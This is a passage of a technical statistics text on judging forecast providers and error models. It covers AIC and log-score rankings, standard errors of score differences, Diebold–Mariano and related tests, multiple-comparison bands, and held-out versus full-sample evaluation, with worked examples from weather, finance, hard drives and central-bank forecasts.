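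Ranking providers by CRPS would not test their calibration either. In the example, the expected CRPS is 0.564 for A and 0.409 for B, so B, the miscalibrated provider, again ranks first. B's misstated spread cancels 44% of the benefit of its information under the log score, but only 6% under the CRPS.

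## Whether a ranking will hold on new data

The difference in AIC between two providers, divided by 2n, estimates the difference in their expected log scores on new forecasts, if the new data come from the same process as the old. AIC gives no standard error for this estimate. The ranking may not hold if the leading provider was lucky or if the process changes.

### How certain is a lead of 36 points?

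In the earlier example, providers A and B had root mean squared errors of 2.0 °C and 2.1 °C over 365 days, and A led by 36 points under normal error models. That is an average of 0.049 nats a day. A's advantage on a single day is

d = ln(σ_B/σ_A) + e_B²/(2σ_B²) − e_A²/(2σ_A²)

where e_A and e_B are the day's errors and σ_A and σ_B are the fitted spreads. The logarithm is the constant 0.049. The other two terms cancel on average, but they vary a lot from day to day. If the errors are normal with correlation ρ, the standard deviation of d is √(1 − ρ²) nats.

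Suppose ρ is 0.87 because both providers start from similar weather models. The standard deviation is then 0.49 nats, ten times the average advantage. Dividing it by √365 gives a standard error of 0.026 nats, so A's lead is 1.9 standard errors, slightly below the 1.96 that a conventional 5% test requires.

This calculation treats the days as independent. If the daily differences have a first-order autocorrelation of 0.3 that fades geometrically, the variance of their mean rises by a factor of 1.3/0.7, or 1.86. The standard error becomes 0.035 nats, and the ratio falls to 1.4. In AIC points, the lead is 36 with a standard error of 26, and its 95% interval runs from −15 to 86.

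| Correlation between the providers' errors | Standard error, independent days (nats) | Ratio, independent days | Ratio with autocorrelation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.052 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.87 | 0.026 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.016 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The same 36 points can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence. When the errors are highly correlated, a difficult day worsens both providers' scores, and the effect mostly cancels in the comparison. An analyst has to calculate the standard error from the daily differences, because neither the providers' separate scores nor their published AIC values show how much cancels.

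With a ratio of 1.4 and no other information about the providers, the probability that A is really better is about 92%. Even if nothing about the process changes, B has about a 16% chance of the better score next year, because luck will also affect next year's scores. If the daily advantage stayed at 0.049 nats, the analyst would need about 760 days of forecasts to reach a ratio of 2.

### Why Akaike weights look so certain

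*Model Selection in Time Series Analysis* (2018), which covers models of one series, points out that analysts usually select a model without considering how strongly a criterion supports it, and suggests weights as a measure of that support. For the two providers, the Akaike weight of B is about 1 in 54 million, which is unrelated to the 8% chance that B is really better.

The weight comes from the likelihood ratio, which measures evidence correctly when one of the two densities generated the outcomes. If B's densities were the true ones given everything both providers knew, A would gain a lead this large by chance in at most one sample in 54 million. But neither provider's densities are true in that sense, because the best combination of the two forecasts has a smaller error variance than either provider alone. With errors correlated at 0.87, that combination puts a weight of 0.31 on B.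 The outcomes favour A on some days and B on others, by more than the likelihood-based weights allow for.

Burnham and Anderson's rules of thumb for AIC differences are also unreliable for comparing providers. Adding a useless parameter to an error model raises the log-likelihood by an amount whose standard deviation is 0.7 nats, regardless of the length of the series. A gap of 10 points, or 5 nats, is therefore strong evidence that the parameter is useful if the errors are independent. The difference in log-likelihood between the two providers has a standard deviation of 9.4 nats after a year of independent days, so a 10-point lead would be only about half a standard deviation. That standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days.

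### Tests for a difference in score

Econometricians have developed several tests that compare a score difference with its standard error.

| Test | Data scored | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Vuong (1989) | The data used for fitting | Independent observations, and models whose densities differ |
| Diebold and Mariano (1995) | Forecasts taken as given | Score differences with a stable mean and dependence that fades |
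| Giacomini and White (2006) | Data after each estimation window | A window of limited length |
| Amisano and Giacomini (2007) | Data after each estimation window | The same, with weights on outcomes set in advance |

Vuong's test divides the difference in maximised log-likelihood by its estimated standard deviation. If the two models are equally far from the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, this ratio is approximately standard normal in large samples. The test is still valid if both models are wrong, and the analyst can subtract the AIC or BIC penalties before dividing. Treating days as independent, as the test does, gives a ratio of 1.9 for providers A and B.

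The test is unreliable when the two densities are almost the same. If the errors are normal, a fitted Student t distribution is nearly identical to a fitted normal one, so the difference and its standard deviation both shrink towards zero and their ratio is no longer normally distributed. Vuong proposes first testing whether the daily differences vary at all. The problem does not arise when comparing two providers whose forecasts differ every day.

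The Diebold–Mariano test works with any score. Its statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(Ω/n), with Ω = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

where d̄ is the mean score difference and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j days apart. The sum Ω is the long-run variance, and including it lowers the ratio in the example from 1.9 to 1.4. The test places its assumptions on the score differences and not on the forecasts, so the analyst does not have to know how the providers work. This makes it the natural choice for comparing providers.

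Giacomini and White test whether anything known when the forecasts were issued predicts which will score better. Suppose provider A is better in winter and provider B is better in summer by the same amount. The average difference over the year is zero, but a user who switches provider with the season gets better forecasts. An analyst can detect this by regressing the score differences on the season. Giacomini and White's approach also treats the way a model is estimated as part of the forecasting method. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) explain in *Comment* that the approach still applies when estimation error persists, for instance because the analyst always refits the model to the latest 365 days.

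Amisano and Giacomini apply this approach to the log score and let the analyst give more weight to some outcomes, such as large losses. If outcome y has weight w(y) and true density g(y), the forecast density with the best expected score is proportional to w(y)g(y) rather than g(y). Unless all the weights are equal, a forecaster can therefore improve their expected score by exaggerating the probability of the outcomes with the largest weights.

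For nested models, the usual critical values can be wrong even on held-out data. If the larger model's extra parameters are useless, the two models' forecasts converge as the estimation sample grows. Hansen and Timmermann describe work by McCracken and others that derives critical values for this case, which depend on whether the estimation window is fixed, rolling or expanding.

### Short records

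The long-run variance is hard to estimate from a few dozen forecasts. Suppose an institution forecasts annual growth two years ahead, so neighbouring errors overlap. The standard estimate of Ω is then γ₀ + 2γ₁. If the sample autocorrelation is below −0.5, this estimate is negative and the test statistic cannot be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this often happens with multi-step forecasts at sample sizes common in practice. Estimators that give distant covariances less weight can guarantee a positive value.

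A positive variance estimate is still imprecise, and treating it as exact makes the test reject too often. *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2015) uses critical values that allow for this imprecision, which keeps the rate of false rejections close to its stated level even in small samples. In one version, the analyst estimates the variance from the m lowest frequencies of the series and compares the statistic with a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With m = 3, the 5% critical value is 2.45 instead of 1.96.

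### Many comparisons at once

Comparisons of providers usually cover several lead times, places or variables. If two providers are equally good at ten lead times and the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten 95% intervals for the difference between them excludes zero.

Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, construct simultaneous confidence bands, which have a stated probability of containing all the true values at once. They resample blocks of consecutive days and keep all scores from the same day together, which preserves most of the dependence over time and all of the correlation between providers. The spread of the averages recalculated from these resamples gives a standard error for each comparison. They then widen every interval by a common factor.

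The simplest factor is the Bonferroni factor, which for J comparisons at the 95% level is the normal quantile at 1 − 0.05/(2J). It is 1.96 for one comparison and 2.81 for ten. Six providers form 15 pairs and need a factor of 2.9, so A's lead of 1.4 standard errors would fall well short. The factor grows slowly, reaching only about 5.5 for a million comparisons. The sup-t band, a narrower alternative, accounts for the correlation between comparisons.

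The bands assume that the average scores are jointly close to normal and that the analyst can estimate their long-run covariance. In simulations with strong dependence over time, the estimated variances were too small, so the sup-t bands for many comparisons missed the true values too often. Pohle and colleagues recommend Bonferroni bands for time series because the extra width of these bands partly offsets the problem. For the log score, an analyst can put bands around average scores or their differences. Percentage improvements are not meaningful because a log score can be zero or negative.

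One application compared two versions of a model that forecasts US growth, inflation and the federal funds rate together. Letting the parameters change over time improved the density forecasts by about 15% on a multivariate form of the CRPS at the shortest horizon. Allowing for dependence over time roughly doubled the width of the ordinary interval. The simultaneous bands were wider still, and at the 90% level they supported an improvement only up to three quarters ahead.

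The other application compares temperature forecasts for Europe in 2022 at 31 lead times. It uses a statistical method to turn forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a data-driven AI model, into distributions. These were significantly more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead, but less accurate beyond 150 hours. A single AIC pooled over lead times would not show this reversal.

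### Should a comparison use all the data?

An analyst choosing an error model for a provider's forecasts can fit every candidate to all the errors and compare AIC or BIC, or fit each candidate to the early errors and score it on the later ones. Economists call the second approach pseudo-out-of-sample because, although the provider's forecasts are real, the analyst already has the later data.

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, argues that much of the literature has misused the Diebold-Mariano test. He and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, but researchers used it to compare models by simulating forecasts from them. He writes that simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist for comparing models, and he calls the belief that held-out comparisons are the only or best insurance against overfitting "largely false". His objection does not apply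 to comparing providers, whose forecasts the analyst takes as given.

The earlier bias example, with 365 independent errors and a known σ of 2 °C, shows the drawback of splitting the sample. In a held-out comparison, the analyst estimates the bias from the first half and keeps the correction if it improves the log score on the second half. Alternatively, the analyst can re-estimate the bias before each day of the second half.

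| Method | Corrects a bias that does not exist | Corrects a real bias of 0.2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| AIC on all the errors | 16% | 69% |
| BIC on all the errors | 1.5% | 30% |
| Score on the second half, one estimate | 35% | 65% |
| Score on the second half, daily re-estimation | 21% | 60% |

AIC makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than either held-out method. A longer record would not reduce the 35% or the 21% if the analyst still splits it in half.

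This agrees with a more general result in *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, a 2003 working paper by Inoue and Kilian that was published in a journal in 2006. They studied which approach selects the model with the smallest squared error on future data. They show that when the process is stable, and under suitable conditions, information criteria eventually select the best approximating model on the list, while simulated forecasts still sometimes select models with too many parameters. Inoue and colleagues (2013) report that the earlier study recommends consistent criteria such as BIC.

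That advice concerns consistency, and with a limited record AIC may still choose the better model for prediction.

### The case for held-out data

Hansen and Timmermann defend held-out tests as protection against data mining, the search through many models for one that happens to fit. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and fitted regressions with four predictors each. With four candidate predictors, only one such regression is possible, and its improvement in fit over the true model exceeds the 5% critical value in 5% of samples. With 25 candidates, the best regression exceeds that value in more than 70% of samples.

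Coefficients fitted to noise make the regression's predictions worse on new data. The analyst would have to try 20 candidate predictors, which means fitting 4,845 regressions, before the best regression passed the same threshold in 5% of samples. A complex model that clearly beats a simple one on held-out data is therefore much harder to dismiss as a product of searching.

An AIC comparison would not have prevented the in-sample failures, because it requires the sum of squares to fall by only 8 for four parameters, while the critical value in this simulation is a fall of 9.49.

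This protection depends on testing against the usual critical value. In the bias example, the analyst used a much weaker standard, keeping any correction that improved the score, however slightly. An analyst can also get misleading results from held-out tests by trying several split dates and reporting the most favourable one. Hansen and Timmermann found that this can more than quadruple a 5% rate of false rejections in simple regressions. They recommend reporting results from both the fitting data and the held-out data, because good held-out results are more likely to be spurious when the model fitted the earlier data poorly.

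Supporters of held-out comparisons also argue that scores over successive periods show when a method worked and when it failed, while a full-sample AIC combines those periods into one number. Diebold agrees that held-out comparisons are useful for studying particular historical episodes. But Inoue and Kilian show that if the process changes in a way the models don't account for, either approach can fail to select the best model on the list.

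Some studies compare models with information criteria and then check the forecasts on held-out data. Iversen, Morales and colleagues (2013) did this in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Solar Irradiance by Stochastic Differential Equations*, using three years of hourly observations from a weather station in western Denmark. They developed their error models on the 2009 and 2010 data, comparing nested models with likelihood-ratio tests and the rest with AIC and BIC. They then used the 2011 data to check whether the forecast distributions had the right coverage.

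A year of data reserved for testing is no longer a fair test if the analyst keeps revising the model until it does well on that year. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) says more generally that even predictive measures become too optimistic when analysts use them to select a model. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) proposes testing whether the whole selection procedure does better than chance before choosing a model, and adds that a significant result does not mean any of the models is fit for its purpose.

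### Eighty models of stock returns

Few studies compare models selected by AIC with models selected by validation, score both on later data, and report standard errors. Most of the available evidence addresses only part of the question.

Bao and colleagues combined ten distributions with eight volatility models and scored all 80 combinations on 1,700 later days. Their study shows how uncertain a large lead can be, but it does not test AIC as a selector because they did not rank the models by AIC on the fitting data. Their benchmark was the GARCH model with normal errors. The best model on the S&P 500 beat it by 0.0407 nats a day, equivalent to 138 AIC points in total, and the best on the NASDAQ index beat it by 0.0218 nats a day, or 74 points.

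The best of 79 competitors is likely to look good by luck, so Bao and colleagues used White's reality check, which resamples the daily differences to find how large the best lead would be if no model beat the benchmark. The p-value was 0.007 for the S&P 500. For the NASDAQ it was 0.145, or 0.097 with Hansen's refinement, which reduces the influence of very poor models. The NASDAQ lead of 74 points over nearly seven years was therefore only moderate evidence that any competitor was better than the benchmark.

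The NASDAQ results also include a failure that a parameter penalty would not predict. One distribution, called Sargan in the study, multiplies the normal density by a polynomial with two extra parameters, for skewness and kurtosis. Setting both to zero gives the normal distribution, so with the same GARCH equation, the Sargan model fits every estimation window at least as well as the normal benchmark when its likelihood is maximized. On new data, it scored 0.0355 nats a day worse than the benchmark, or 60 nats in total.

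Estimating two extra parameters from 1,703 days should lower the total log-likelihood over those 1,700 forecasts by about one nat, and AIC corrects only for this expected loss. The other 59 nats must have another cause, such as a change in the distribution of returns, a few extreme days or a numerical search that missed the maximum.

### Selecting among forecasting models

*Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022) tested how the number of candidate models affects the forecast accuracy of models chosen by AICc. The study used 50,045 monthly series from forecasting competitions and kept the last 18 months of each for testing. It measured accuracy by the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the forecast's mean absolute error by that of a simple seasonal forecast on the earlier data, so lower is better.

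| Candidates offered to AICc | Scaled error on the last 18 months |
|---|---|
| All 19 exponential smoothing models | 1.046 |
| 15 models, without multiplicative trends | 0.947 |
| Reduced list of 8 models | 0.942 |
| ARIMA models of order 1 or less (5) | 0.962 |
| ARIMA models of order 4 or less (70) | 0.931 |
| ARIMA models of order 8 or less (495) | 0.941 |

Most of the problems in the exponential smoothing list came from four models with multiplicative trends, which multiply the forecast by a growth factor every month. A factor of 1.05 raises the forecast by 5% after one month but by 141% after 18 months. AICc estimates accuracy one step ahead, so a model can have a low AICc and still produce forecasts that grow far too large in later months.

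The same problem appears to a lesser degree with the larger ARIMA lists. Beyond order 4, adding candidates made the selected forecasts slightly worse, and Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that information criteria may not penalise overfitting enough. The results were very similar with AIC and BIC. On daily sales data from Walmart, cutting the list from six models to four made almost no difference to selection by AICc, with scaled errors of 0.713 and 0.714.

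Petropoulos and colleagues did not test AICc against validation, which needs longer series and more computing time. Other studies offer mixed evidence on that comparison. According to *fETSmcs* (2022), Billah and colleagues found in 2006 that information criteria did better than the usual form of validation for exponential smoothing. In *Model combinations through revised base-rates* (2021), BIC chose the same model for 44.6% of yearly series, although that model was the most accurate for only 24.1%. Validation spread its choices more evenly, but that difference alone does not show which method forecasts better.

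An analyst who needs forecasts several steps ahead can avoid part of the problem by fitting and scoring the error model at that lead time. The forecast periods will overlap, which makes the errors dependent, so the standard errors have to account for that dependence.

### Hard drives in nine later years

Amer and Long (2026) ran a large test on later data in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*. They used the daily records that Backblaze, a cloud storage company, publishes on its hard drives. The study covers 504,624 drives of 99 models, and 31,881 of those drives failed. For each of nine successive years, Amer and Long fitted statistical models to the records up to the end of that year and scored the predicted failure counts for the following year.

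The choice of lifetime distribution mattered less than knowing which drive models were in use. The analysis began with a Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate rise or fall with age. Replacing it with two competing Weibulls improved the log score, but accounting for differences between drive models improved it about 4.3 times as much.

A model can predict average failures well and still produce intervals that are far too narrow. For 169 combinations of drive model and year, 95% intervals that ignored year-to-year variation in failure rates contained only 44% of the failure counts. Intervals that allowed for this variation, both across the fleet and for each drive model, contained 92%. Treating drives that share a bad year as independent exaggerates the evidence, as does treating correlated forecast errors as independent.

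The log score and the error in the total number of failures also ranked the statistical models differently. Letting each drive model have its own wear-out pattern improved the log score, but the median forecasts exceeded the total by 50–73%. A statistical model with a common wear-out pattern and shared yearly variation came within 4%. This may be because the log score rewards a good distribution for each group, while a few large groups with forecasts that are much too high can dominate the total. Someone ordering replacement drives would care more about the total.

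Amer and Long also used the nine test years while developing their models, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. The test covers only short-range predictions. Models with similar forecasts for three years ahead differed by up to 18 percentage points in their estimates of the probability that a drive survives fifteen years, and only 2% of the recorded operating time came from drives more than eight years old.

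### When the process changes

In November 2007 the US Federal Reserve began publishing estimates of uncertainty with its economic projections. The midpoint of its policymakers' projections for unemployment in the last quarter of 2010 was 4.8%. Over the previous twenty years, the root mean squared error of such forecasts had been 1.1 percentage points. Unemployment turned out to be 9.6%, so the error was 4.4 times the historical root mean squared error.

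*Estimates of Uncertainty around the RBA's Forecasts* (2012), a Reserve Bank of Australia study, calculates that an error this large should occur once in 80,000 forecasts if errors are normal with a constant variance. The study suggests it is more likely that the variance changed or that the errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution. It leans towards heavier tails because later errors were modest.

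Under the normal model, the log score for this forecast is 10.5 nats, compared with an expected 1.5. A Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same root mean squared error would have scored 6.8, but the earlier record gave little reason to choose it. Even if the errors followed that t distribution, it would fit twenty independent annual errors better than the normal by only about 0.9 nats on average, not counting the small extra gain from fitting noise. To select the t distribution, AIC requires a gain of 1 nat and AICc about 1.2.

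If the financial crisis changed the process, no criterion computed on data from before 2007 could have revealed it. Holding out the last few of those years would not have helped either, because they were calm too. AIC corrects for estimating parameters from a limited sample, and a confidence interval for a score difference allows for sampling variation, but both rely on the future resembling the sample.

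Central banks deal with this partly by judgement. The Bank of England starts from average past errors and adjusts them for current conditions. The Federal Reserve publishes its average errors and states whether uncertainty seems higher or lower than normal. Forecasters can also let a model's parameters drift. In the comparison by Pohle and colleagues, this improved density forecasts by about 6.2% and mean forecasts by about 1.8% over all horizons and variables, with considerable uncertainty at the longer horizons.

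A ranking of providers can also change when a provider changes its system. Suppose that B upgrades its system after the first year and its root mean squared error falls from 2.1 °C to 1.9 °C, while A's stays at 2.0 °C. B leads by 37 points in the second year, but A still leads by 2 points over both years together, with one fitted spread per provider. A Diebold–Mariano test on the combined record would find almost no difference, because it assumes that the average difference did not change. An analyst who knows the date of the upgrade can use only the second year, but halving the number of forecasts makes the standard error of the mean difference about 41% larger.
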